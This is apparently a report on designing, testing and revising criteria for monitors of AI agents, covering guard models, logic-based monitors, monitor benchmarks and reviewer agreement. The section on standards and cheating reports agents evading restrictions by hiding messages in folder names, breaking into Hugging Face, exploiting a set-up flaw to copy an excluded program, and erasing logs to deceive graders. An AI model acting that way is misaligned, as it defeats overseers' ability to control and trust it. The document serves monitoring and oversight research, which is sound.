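GSPR first learns from 1,383 worked explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose prompt included the correct answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes several answers to the same case, and a program scores each one:

reward = format × (α₁ × safety + α₂ × category), with α₁ + α₂ = 1

The safety score is 1 if the model judged correctly whether the text is safe, and 0 if not. The category score is 1 if it named the right policy. The format score is 1 for an answer that follows the required layout, 0.5 for one that rambles after its reasoning, and 0 for one that breaks the layout. With equal weights, a well-formatted answer that flags the accountants' email under "hate speech" earns 0.5, and one that cites the customer-data criterion earns 1. Training then compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of answers. If four answers earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0,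 the average is 0.5, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the first and less likely to produce ones like the last. Rewarding the category separately discourages the model from reaching the right verdict but naming the wrong policy.

Li and colleagues tested GSPR on four benchmarks outside its training set and report that it generalises better than earlier guard models. Other tests suggest that how well a model applies policies it did not see in training depends heavily on the policy. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes an unrelated model with the same name, compares models on standard safety benchmarks and a set of held-out policies. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 90.5 out of 100 there, but Gemma 4 26B, which has had no special training as a guard, reached 90.3.

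SafePyramid reports weaker results for gpt-oss-safeguard. The larger version, with 120 billion parameters, matched the answer key exactly in 38.6% of cases with independent rules, but in only 2.0% once the policies included exceptions and conditions. That score rose to 42.3% when the model judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already in place. So it could often apply a rule with its exceptions, but it could rarely find and combine them in a policy of 29 rules. When the policies used invented terms, it scored only 8.0% even one rule at a time. The customer-data criterion uses ordinary words, so it should suit such a model better than the policies with invented terms, but its long list of exclusions is a reason to test it separately.

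Results on one benchmark are a poor guide to results on another. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model from the same project as DynaBench, scores an F1 of 0.731 on that benchmark. On SafePyramid, it found exactly the right set of violated rules in about 2% of cases, even when it judged one rule at a time. The four-billion-parameter version of the rule-numbering *AdaGuard* has an accuracy of 89.3% on the AdaptiveSafety benchmark and 71.8% on DynaBench.

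Checking rules one at a time normally takes a separate model call for each rule, which is slow for a long policy. Pitis and colleagues' verifier foundation model (VFM) processes the transcript once, stores the result and then evaluates each criterion as a separate branch. A branch can use the transcript but not the other criteria, so adding a rule about code uploads cannot change the verdict on customer data. On one H100 graphics processor, the four-billion-parameter version checked 1,000 criteria against a transcript of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) in 1.8 seconds. The researchers estimated that an ordinary language model of the same size, with the transcript stored in the same way, would take 6.8 seconds.

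The VFM also loses accuracy on new policies. After training on criteria from three sets of rules, including the EU's AI Act and data protection law, it correctly judged 88.8% of new cases under those rules, but only 77.7% of cases under American health privacy rules and payment card standards, which it had not trained on. GPT-5.4, with no extra training, scored 83.9% and 75.5% respectively. The cases were synthetic, and the VFM's lead over GPT-5.4 on the new rules is small. An earlier version of the VFM, without training on this task, scored about 68% on both. An operator can therefore add a criterion to such a model by typing it in, but should expect to supply some labelled examples if the model has not trained on the subject.

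Whether anyone can explain a flag depends on the model. GSPR names a policy and writes out its reasoning, which deserves the same caution as any model's account of its own verdict. The VFM gives probabilities for yes, no and "N/A" on each criterion, but no reason. It uses "N/A" both for criteria that do not apply and for criteria it cannot judge from the transcript. If a criterion asks whether an attachment contains customer data, an email with no attachment needs no action, but one with an unreadable attachment may need a reviewer. The operator would have to add a question to tell the two apart.

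The VFM also needs criteria written as simple questions, and it does not represent dependencies between the questions. The operator might ask whether the agent sent data outside the company, whether the data identifies a customer and whether the user allowed the transfer, but something else has to combine the three answers.

### Combining judgements with logic

PL-Guard does the combining with explicit rules. Someone first divides the policy into predicates, which are simple statements that can be true or false of a case, and writes rules that connect them. Chatterji and colleagues wrote theirs by hand with help from GPT-5.5. When a case arrives, a language model has to say whether each predicate is true or false, and PL-Guard takes the probabilities of the two possible answers:

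p = P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, then p is 0.75. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts, uses these values to calculate the probability of each rule. If the probability of the rule for an unsafe answer exceeds 0.5, PL-Guard recommends refusing or rewriting.

The customer-data criterion could become this rule:

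violation if sentOutside and customerData and not permitted

Suppose the model gives "sentOutside" 0.98 and "customerData" 0.95 for the accountants' email. Permission is less certain, because the user did tell the agent to share something with the accountants, so the model gives "permitted" 0.45. ProbLog treats the three as independent and multiplies them, using 0.55 as the probability that the email was not permitted: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.51, just enough for a flag. If the model had given "permitted" 0.50, the result would have been 0.47 and the email would have passed. Even though the rule is clear, a small difference in how the model interprets "share the sales totals" determines whether the email is flagged.

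Multiplying the probabilities of a rule's conditions makes a flag less likely with each added condition, even if the model is fairly confident of every one. Three conditions with a probability of 0.75 each give a combined probability of only 0.42. A threshold that suits short rules may therefore be too high for long ones. Chatterji and colleagues also warn that the model's probabilities are not calibrated, meaning that statements it rates at 0.75 may not be true three quarters of the time.

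The researchers tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. PL-Guard checked each of a chatbot's draft answers and signalled whether the chatbot should rewrite it, and a separate model graded the final answers. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with a prompted judge in place of PL-Guard, and also tested the chatbot with the policy itself and no monitor.

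| Method | Harmful answers (of 200) | Needless refusals or restrictions (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No policy or monitor | 44 | 5 |
| Policy given to the chatbot | 0 | 83 |
| Prompted judge | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

PL-Guard let through 11 fewer harmful answers than the judge but limited 23 more harmless ones. A company might accept that trade-off when screening for instructions on making weapons but not when screening everyday emails to accountants. More detailed rules helped slightly. With four predicates, PL-Guard let through four harmful answers and limited 41 harmless ones, and with 16 it reached the figures in the table. Going from 16 to 24 predicates changed neither figure. These differences depend on a handful of prompts, and all the results come from one chatbot and one benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how many predicates a policy needs.

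The main benefit is that people can trace an error to its source. One XSTest prompt sought another person's official record, and the chatbot explained which government office to approach. The model assigned a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the answer was. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.006, so PL-Guard kept the answer, which the grading model then counted as harmful. The arithmetic was correct, but no predicate covered whether the record belonged to someone else or whether the user had authority to see it. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates for both. They also point out that directing someone to the proper office is arguably safe, so the benchmark's label may be wrong.

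### Rules about what happened earlier

PL-Guard examines one request and one answer, but permission and disclosure may lie far apart in an agent's trajectory. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with symbols for time. In this notation, the core of the customer-data criterion is:

□ ∀d ( sensitive(d) ∧ sentOutside(d) → ◆ approved(d) )

The square means "always", and ∀d means "for every piece of data d". The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and the solid diamond means "at some earlier time". The whole formula means that whenever any sensitive data d is sent outside, d has already been approved. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas of this shape for destructive actions, payments and exports of data.

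Writing the rule this way exposes a gap. The formula requires approval for the data but ignores who receives it, so permission to send the delivery list to Dana would also cover posting the list on a public website. Adding the recipient, r, closes the gap:

□ ∀d ∀r ( sensitive(d) ∧ sentOutside(d, r) → ◆ approved(d, r) )

To apply this formula, a monitor reads the trajectory as a series of events and keeps a list of approved pairs. The user's message adds the pair "sales totals, accountants". When the agent emails the customer table to the accountants, the monitor checks the list for "customer table, accountants", doesn't find it and flags the email. An approval counts no matter how many steps earlier it came.

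Approvals can also expire. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' demonstrations, consent lasts 24 hours, so their monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after. The researchers wrote the logs the monitor checked, so the demonstration shows what the notation can express but does not measure accuracy in practice. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a similar monitor blocked an agent's repair work when approval was missing or out of date.

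The choice of logic limits which criteria an operator can write. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that basic logic about the past cannot add up numbers. The customer-data criterion treats a leak as critical if it involves more than 100 customers. An agent that sends 20 records in each of six emails exceeds that limit only in total, so the monitor needs either a richer logic that can count across events or a separate counter. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes other variants, including one that measures by how much a system meets or misses a numerical requirement.

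Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC, a method in which a language model labels what happens at each step and a program checks the order of events against logical formulas. They ran it on logs of agents that had moved packages, followed recipes and carried out science tasks in simulated environments. Small models working with TRAC matched or beat much larger models that judged the whole log from a prompt. Giving the large models the correct facts for every step did not reliably help them, which means that much of their difficulty lay in reasoning about order. The comparison somewhat favours TRAC because the researchers defined the right answers using its own formulas with perfect labels, while the prompted models worked from descriptions in ordinary language.

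Formal rules can also be enforced before a model acts. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stops a model from generating a tool call that would break a rule and has it generate a permitted one instead. The paper reports that every action in its tests complied with the formal rules. Whether those actions also complied with the original policy depends on how accurately the policy was translated into rules.

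When a rule fires, TRAC records the steps that led to its verdict, which makes the explanation unusually precise. For the accountants' email, a reviewer would see the user's message, the approval the monitor extracted from it and the later transfer that no approval covered, and could dispute any of them.

In Alamdari and colleagues' design, the operator can also add or remove a rule without rebuilding the monitor, as long as any new rule uses predicates the monitor already has. A rule that a manager must approve large transfers, for example, would need a new predicate for the manager's approval and a reliable way to detect that approval.

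### Who decides what counts as "sensitive" or "approved"?

Once the monitor has established that the table is sensitive and that nobody approved sharing it, the formula determines what follows. The formula can't be used to establish either fact. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, if the labels contain no errors and leave out nothing relevant, nothing the agent does after TRAC reports a violation could make the record comply. If a model mislabels the user's "share the sales totals" as approval for the customer table, the monitor will apply the formula correctly and still let the email through.

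In Kekatos and colleagues' tests, what was flagged depended on how tool calls were labelled. They replayed recorded agent runs and labelled each call by keywords in the tool's name, so that "delete" marked a destructive action and words of consent marked an approval. On a set of 483 attacks built from harmless-looking steps, four implementations of the same rules flagged the same 347. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to mislead an agent, changing how the program sorted the tools moved the detection rate between 69% and 80%, and the share of harmless runs it flagged between 26% and 44%. An early version of the program searched for "ack" as a sign of approval, which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools.

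Even with corrected labels, the rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%) while catching 70.1% of successful attacks. The main reason for the false flags is that none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message and never gets to respond to what the agent proposes. The condition "was approved earlier" is therefore always false, and the rule about exports flags every export. In another benchmark, τ-bench, agents have to ask before they change anything, and the user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. A company that wants to use such rules may first have to make its agents ask for approval and record the answer.

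That would not settle every case under the customer-data criterion, because permission in the original request also counts. "Send the March delivery list to Dana at the courier firm" authorises the transfer, but the record contains no approval event. Something has to read the sentence, decide which data and which recipient it covers, and match "the March delivery list" to a file that may have a different name. A language model is the obvious choice for this, but it can misread permission, as it can in a prompted monitor.

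One workaround is to replace approval with a fact that the record does contain. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. Flags on harmless runs fell from 11 of 25 to six, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email checked whether the recipient was in the user's contacts or calendar. A company could adopt that rule for customer data and avoid interpreting anyone's words, but it would then be checking whether the recipient is known instead of whether the sharing was approved. Its accountants would almost certainly be in the address book, so the rule would miss the email with the customer table.

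The word "sensitive" raises the same difficulty. If the company has marked its customer database as sensitive, a program can label everything the agent reads from it, but the label has to stay attached when the agent copies or summarises the data. If the database is unmarked or the label is lost, a classifier or a language model has to inspect the contents. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* leaves validating approvals and classifying content to separate software, and the temporal monitor never receives the raw reports. This keeps confidential text out of the monitor, but the monitor also cannot detect when the other software is wrong.

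### Choosing and combining routes

The routes work well together because the parts of a criterion differ. In the customer-data criterion, a fixed list can show whether the accountants count as outside the company, and a classifier can look for customer records in the attachment. A language model is better suited to judging whether the user's words gave permission, and a temporal rule can check that the permission came first. Each part can then change separately, so adding the accountants to the approved list would not require retraining the classifier.

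A cheap model can also reduce the number of rules that a more expensive one has to check. On DynaBench, Pitis and colleagues had the VFM pick the three rules that each dialogue was most likely to have broken and gave only those to Gemma 4 26B. The pair reached an F1 of 0.946, compared with 0.885 for the VFM alone and 0.922 for Gemma with every rule in its original wording. The VFM's three choices included a broken rule in every dialogue that had one. On the insurance calls, however, similar models confidently marked about a fifth of real violations as compliant. An operator should therefore test the cheap model on real cases, to see which violations it discards, before relying on it.

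| Route | What decides whether the user gave permission | Cost of changing the criterion | Explanation for a flag | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in a prompt | The model reads the policy and the user's words | Edit the text and retest the whole policy | A named criterion and a written reason, either of which may be wrong | Keyword matches, exceptions applied too readily, lost track of order, refusals to judge |
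| Classifier trained on generated examples | How closely the case resembles the training examples | Generate new examples, retrain, reset the threshold and retest | A score, plus a name if each criterion has its own classifier | Gaps and wrong labels in the examples, confident misses on real cases |
| Model trained to apply any policy | The model reads the policy and the user's words | Edit the text, and perhaps add training examples for an unfamiliar subject | Usually a named criterion, and a written reason from some models | Exceptions lost in long policies, lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones |
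| Formal rules | A separate program or model supplies "approved" as a fact | Edit a rule, but build and test a detector for each new predicate | The facts used and the rule that connects them | Wrong or missing facts, many needless flags when the record lacks approvals |

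## How exact should a criterion be?

The customer-data criterion treats a leak as critical if it involves more than 100 customers. Applying that part only requires counting, but deciding whether "share the sales totals" gave permission takes judgement. Legal theorists would call the limit of 100 a rule, because its author decided in advance which fact matters. A standard names a goal or quality, such as "reasonable care", and the person applying it has to work out what that requires in each case.

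A company that wants to prevent leaks could write a rule, such as "flag any email that sends more than 100 customer records to an address that is not on the approved list", or a standard, such as "flag any disclosure of customer data beyond what the task needs". The rule would miss an email with 60 patients' medical histories. The standard would cover that email, but two reviewers could disagree about what a task needs. Most criteria contain both kinds of wording, so their writers have to choose between them for each clause.

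### Why exact wording still leaves doubtful cases

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed the problem in 1958 using an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains Hart's view that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a toy car or roller skates might not be. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's language could never determine the outcome by itself. He imagined residents who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to say whether it breaks the rule without asking what the rule is for.

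Hart also wrote of the "open texture" of language, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. However carefully people define a word, a case may come up that none of them imagined. The customer-data criterion defines "outside the company" as any person, account or service that is not on a list of approved destinations. Under this seemingly exact definition, records that an agent sends to an approved account would not count as leaving the company, even if a criminal had taken over the account. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart considered open texture an advantage because it lets people interpret rules sensibly in situations that the rule-makers did not foresee.

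A monitor that matches commands against a fixed list cannot benefit from this, because it has no access to the list's purpose. A language model might, if the policy states each criterion's purpose as well as its wording. The author of the customer-data criterion could add that it exists to keep customers' details away from people who have no legitimate reason to see them. A model could then recognise the hijacked account as a problem, if the transcript contained evidence of the hijacking.

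### What rules and standards cost

The best argument for rules is that people can predict and check how a monitor will apply them. An employee can work out before starting a task whether the monitor will block it. A tester can write cases with undisputed answers, and a reviewer can show that a flag was wrong. If the rule is exact enough, someone can write it in formal logic and have a program check it.

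*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adds that vague principles are more dangerous for AI than for courts. Judges follow precedent, higher courts correct them, and American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone. A model that interprets a principle usually has no such checks. In one of the paper's demonstrations, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple then asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. It later let them out because it judged that holding them longer risked more harm than good, and Asimov's wording supports both decisions.

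Standards are most valuable when an agent does something that nobody thought to prohibit. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, using credentials they had been given for downloading software. At first they wrote the notes in files. In July, after OpenAI limited the requests agents could make to the store, they put messages in folder names instead. A rule against uploading text files would have missed the folder names, but a standard against "communicating with other agents through channels not meant for it" would have covered both methods. Applying the standard would still require judgement, because OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool and does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself.

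In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the author does most of this work before anyone acts. With a standard, the people who follow it and the courts that apply it do much of the work later, case by case. Rules therefore take more effort to write but less to use. That extra effort is more worthwhile when similar cases come up often, while a standard is better when cases are rare or differ greatly.

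Suppose a company needs 40 hours to write and test an exact rule but only two hours to write a standard, and each flag under the standard takes a reviewer three minutes longer to settle. The rule starts to save time after 760 flags. That takes about eight days at 100 flags a day but 152 years at five flags a year, and the company's software will have changed long before then. The calculation leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which matters more if the behaviour is rare but disastrous.

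### When is a shortcut cheating?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build a working attack on a software flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure that skill, so it counted looking for the solutions online as cheating. It also reviewed earlier training runs and found that the vast majority of cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in version history, the record of a project's past changes. Programmers are expected to do both in their daily work. OpenAI acknowledges that finding shortcuts "can even be the desired behavior", which makes it hard to draw the boundary during training.

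An exact rule about the action alone will fail here, because whether copying is acceptable depends on what the task was for, and therefore which sources the agent was allowed to use. "Flag any agent that copies an existing solution" would flag good engineering, and "Flag an agent only if it gets past an access control" would miss one that copied its test answers from a public website.

Some tasks state which sources the agent may not use. One agent had to recreate a software library and could send inputs to the original program and compare the outputs, but it was not allowed to access the program itself. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the program and copied it, and the training system rewarded the result. This is easy to call cheating because the task excluded access to the original. A workable criterion might therefore be "the agent obtains its answer from a source that the task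 excludes". The people who write the tasks would then have to state the exclusions, and a monitor would still have to guess whenever they forgot.

Concealment is easier to define than cheating. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to hide how they had obtained an answer by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. An agent seldom has a legitimate reason to mislead the program that grades it, so a separate criterion could cover concealment even while people disagree about which shortcuts are acceptable.

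"Misaligned" is hard to define for a different reason. Calling a trajectory misaligned usually implies that the agent knowingly broke its developer's specification. Suppose an agent emails the accountants the full customer table instead of the sales totals. If its chain of thought includes "they only asked for totals, but I'll send everything and hope nobody checks", the label fits. If the chain of thought contains only "attaching the file", the agent may have picked the wrong file by mistake. The tool call is identical in both cases, and the record may contain nothing else that shows whether the agent knew.

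The concept is still useful when the evidence is clear, as it sometimes is. OpenAI describes its models as "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the grader. Collecting such cases can teach a developer a good deal about how its agents misbehave. But a company that wants to stop leaks is better served by a criterion based on what information left the company, because customers suffer the same harm whether or not the agent meant to leak it.

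### How monitors handle behaviour that nobody has defined

*AutoMonitor-Bench* tests monitors that are given almost no criterion. It contains 1,505 instances of misbehaviour, each paired with an acceptable response to the same kind of task. The misbehaviour falls into three categories. Safety and permission violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request, are usually explicit in the text. In the sycophancy and bias category, a model that had answered a question correctly switches to a wrong answer after a hint such as "I'm certain that the answer is D". Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored, such as by writing instructions to the program that reviews the model's work.

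The researchers tested 22 language models as monitors. With a plain prompt, the monitor had to carry out a "safety and integrity audit" and answer true or false. With a second prompt, it also had to name the type of misbehaviour, grade its severity and quote the evidence. Neither prompt defined misbehaviour. The table averages the published rates for four of the models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B.

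| Category | Missed, plain prompt | Missed, evidence prompt | False alarms, plain prompt | False alarms, evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 18% | 13% | 42% | 55% |
| Sycophancy and bias | 34% | 27% | 20% | 29% |
| Specification gaming | 22% | 9% | 54% | 66% |

Explicit violations were generally the easiest to catch. With the plain prompt, three of the four models missed between 1% and 14% of them, although GPT-4o-mini missed 49%. Sycophancy was harder to catch, probably because it can affect a whole line of reasoning without being identifiable in any single sentence. The monitors caught most specification gaming, but they were bad at telling it from legitimate work and also flagged more than half of the honest solutions.

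The second prompt, which demanded evidence, reduced misses in all four models but increased false alarms in three of them, by 12 to 22 percentage points overall. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, had slightly fewer false alarms. The increase occurred even though the prompt told the monitor to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. The researchers suspect that a monitor told to quote evidence reads too much into whatever it can quote. The second prompt also asked for categories and severity, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from demanding evidence.

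Across all 22 models, miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). An operator who wrote only "flag misbehaviour" would in effect be setting the policy through their choice of model.

Training a monitor on examples did not teach it the general idea either. When the researchers trained a small model to spot insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. The model had learned a specific pattern, much as if someone had given it a narrow rule.

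Some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct. For harmful questions, the "acceptable" response is the one people preferred out of two, and that reply can still be harmful. The specification gaming cases are probably clearer than those in real work, because the researchers provoked them with planted hints and kept only those that two reviewers both considered gaming.

### Measuring agreement

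A company can find out how exact a criterion is in practice by having two people apply it separately to the same cases. Suppose that two reviewers each read 100 trajectories and reach these verdicts:

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Reviewer A clears | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 90 cases out of 100. But they would sometimes agree even if neither had read anything. If each flagged a random quarter of the cases, both would flag about 6.25% of them (0.25 × 0.25) and both would clear about 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75), so they would agree on 62.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond this, as a share of how far they could have got:

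kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more reviewers. By common convention, values between about 0.4 and 0.6 count as moderate and those between 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial, but these boundaries have no mathematical basis.

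Kappa can mislead when the behaviour is rare, as it usually is in monitoring. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 trajectories and each flags ten, with five flagged by both. They agree on 99% of the cases, but chance alone would produce about 98% agreement, so kappa is only 0.49. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Raters scored AI models built for maps and satellite images, and on one attribute they agreed on 13 of 14 models but had a kappa of 0, because nearly every model got the same score. The paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this imbalance.

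A company should publish the four cell counts along with kappa, so that readers can calculate any of these measures. It can also give reviewers a sample with a higher proportion of suspected violations than ordinary traffic. Kappa will then measure how well the reviewers agree on doubtful cases, instead of depending on two or three rare ones.

Reviewers may agree on whether something happened but not on how bad it was. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people judged whether AI replies were sycophantic and to what degree. Average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.58 for the yes-or-no question. An earlier version of the paper had reported 0.71 for a group of three raters and concluded that the concept was well defined. The five raters agreed poorly on the degree of sycophancy. A monitoring policy that grades flags by severity therefore needs exact wording for the grades too.

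### How often do judges disagree about a published specification?

OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave, gives judges much more detail than the word "misbehaviour". *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used the spec to assess 5,000 responses from five OpenAI models. The requests were made difficult by setting two values against each other, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each received the whole spec and judged every response. Because o3 was also one of the five models being assessed, it judged its own responses too.

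Claude found 48.1% of the responses non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. If Claude and o3 had flagged responses at random at these rates, they would have agreed on about half. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. The models would probably disagree less on ordinary requests, but a monitoring policy is most needed for difficult ones.

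People do not necessarily agree with each other more than they agree with models. In *SpecEval* (2025), three paid annotators judged whether responses complied with individual statements in the Model Spec. On average, each annotator agreed with the model judges at least as well as with the other annotators. The kappa values were low throughout, which the paper attributes to most responses being compliant. The result is therefore useful for comparing people with models, but it is a poor measure of how clear the specification is.

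He and colleagues found similar disagreement over much shorter texts. They rewrote 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 as simple requirements, and had five openly available models judge real chatbot conversations against each one. For 20 of the 56, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the requirement that a response "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. Judges can easily disagree about this requirement because a reply that corrects someone's spelling, for example, shows no desire of any kind, and they have to decide whether that counts as a violation.

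Lawyers have methods for such questions, and He and colleagues adapted 12 of them as instructions for the models. One tells the judge to read a rule narrowly and keep to its text, and another tells it to read broadly in light of the rule's purpose. Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly, though this varied by rule. Giving every judge the same method generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, but some methods worked for one rule and not for another. An operator could try this by adding a sentence to the monitoring policy, such as "apply the exceptions only as written, but read 'customer data' broadly".

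Rewording the rules had a larger effect. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. In this experiment, a single model acted as 12 judges by using each method in turn. A requirement that a response "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty had an average entropy of 0.265, which fell to 0.027 when the wording became "must not promote or condone".

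The new version is easier to apply because a cake recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, whereas a literal reader of the old version could object that the recipe does nothing to oppose torture. But the new version also accepts a reply that discusses slavery without criticising it, which the rule's author may have wanted to exclude. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. nevertheless caution that more consistent judgements may not match what a rule's author intended.

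### What disagreement reveals about a criterion

A company can see from low agreement that its reviewers reach different verdicts, but it has to ask them why. For example, two reviewers might disagree about the agent that sent the March delivery list to Dana at the courier firm. One may think that Dana has left the firm, which somebody can check. They may differ over whether a "delivery list" includes customers' phone numbers, and then the criterion needs a definition or an example. Or they may agree on the facts and on what every word means, but one of them believes that a company should never pass on a customer's address without asking the customer. Someone has to settle that last disagreement before more exact wording can record the decision.

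Most of the disagreements that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues examined by hand were differences of interpretation rather than oversights. In one, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the model explained a simplified example. The judge o3 flagged the response as financial advice without a disclaimer, while Claude classed it as acceptable educational material. A sentence in the specification on whether worked examples need disclaimers could settle this.

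In a harder case, a user wanted to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal because the specification lets a model push back against requests that go against the user's interests. Claude considered it a violation because the specification also lets users have their own material transformed. The two judges disagreed about whether respect for the survivor's story should outweigh her descendant's wishes, and thoughtful people would disagree about that too. A majority vote among judges would produce a verdict but hide that nobody had decided this question.

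The people who write a criterion sometimes hold incompatible values. When Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations. Another was that nobody should train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. He et al. cite the pair as an example of conflicting principles. A drafter could write a sentence vague enough for both groups to accept, as legislators often do, but the groups would then disagree about individual flags.

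The five models in He and colleagues' study all preferred broad readings, so models can agree closely on a reading that the people who wrote the criterion never intended. Before relying on the models' agreement, a company should have those people judge some of the same cases without seeing the models' answers.

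## How are criteria tested and revised?

Comparing a monitor's verdicts with those of the people who wrote the criterion is one step in a longer cycle. A team lists the outcomes it fears, drafts criteria for them and labels some example trajectories. It runs the monitor on the examples and rewords the criteria where the monitor's verdicts differ from the reviewers'. Then it sets the threshold, deploys the monitor, and uses the flags and misses from real work to repeat the cycle.

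Starting from outcomes helps keep the criteria from being too narrow. Suppose a company uses agents to answer customers' emails and fears that customer records will reach outsiders. If the team starts from the last leak it remembers, in which an agent posted an error log on a public site, it will probably write a criterion about error logs. Starting from the outcome lets the team consider other ways an agent could leak records, such as attachments, shared links and web forms. The team also has to consider what would appear in the trajectory. A customer's complaint weeks after a leak wouldn't, so the criterion has to describe the sending of the data rather than the harm that followed.

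The examples used to test a criterion should include acceptable cases that closely resemble the bad ones, because a monitor is likely to get those wrong. Reviewers should label the examples before they see the monitor's verdicts. If two reviewers label each case separately, the team can measure their agreement, for instance with Cohen's kappa. The team should hold back some of the labelled cases until it has finished revising the criterion. Each rewording responds to particular errors, so the criterion gradually comes to fit the cases the team keeps looking at, and only fresh cases can show whether it has improved in general.

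The threshold is chosen after the wording because new wording changes the monitor's scores. A threshold of 0.8 that worked well for the old criterion may produce twice as many flags with the new one.

### Finding out what to reword

Comparing labels and rewording criteria has a precedent in content moderation. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how policy experts could refine a rule about what people may post. They wrote a guideline and labelled a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then used the guideline to label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, looked for ambiguity in the definitions and clarified the text. They repeated the labelling and clarifying until they were satisfied. GPT-4 could then apply the finished policy itself or, for large volumes, label training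 data for a smaller model.

OpenAI claimed that this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. OpenAI also warned that the model's judgements could reflect biases from its training, and wanted people to spend their time on the complex edge cases that matter most for refining a policy. A team that refines a policy this way may partly fit it to the quirks of one model, so the team should repeat the comparison when it changes the model behind the monitor.

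A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not what to change. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) addresses this for criteria learned from experts' comments on documents. A language model uses the current criteria to predict what an expert would say. A second model receives the prediction, the criteria behind it, the expert's actual comment and a judge's reasoning about how well the prediction matches the comment. To edit the criteria, the second model has to work out which ones are too broad, redundant or unclear about when they apply, which are missing, and which already work.

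A team revising a monitoring policy can sort its errors in the same way. If the customer-data criterion flags every invoice that an agent sends to the customer being billed, the criterion is too broad and needs an exclusion. If the monitor misses a deleted database, the team has to write a new criterion, because rewording one about disclosure won't help. If reviewers disagree about test accounts, the criterion should state whether it covers those accounts. If two criteria always flag the same cases, the team may need to merge them so that reviewers don't handle each case twice.

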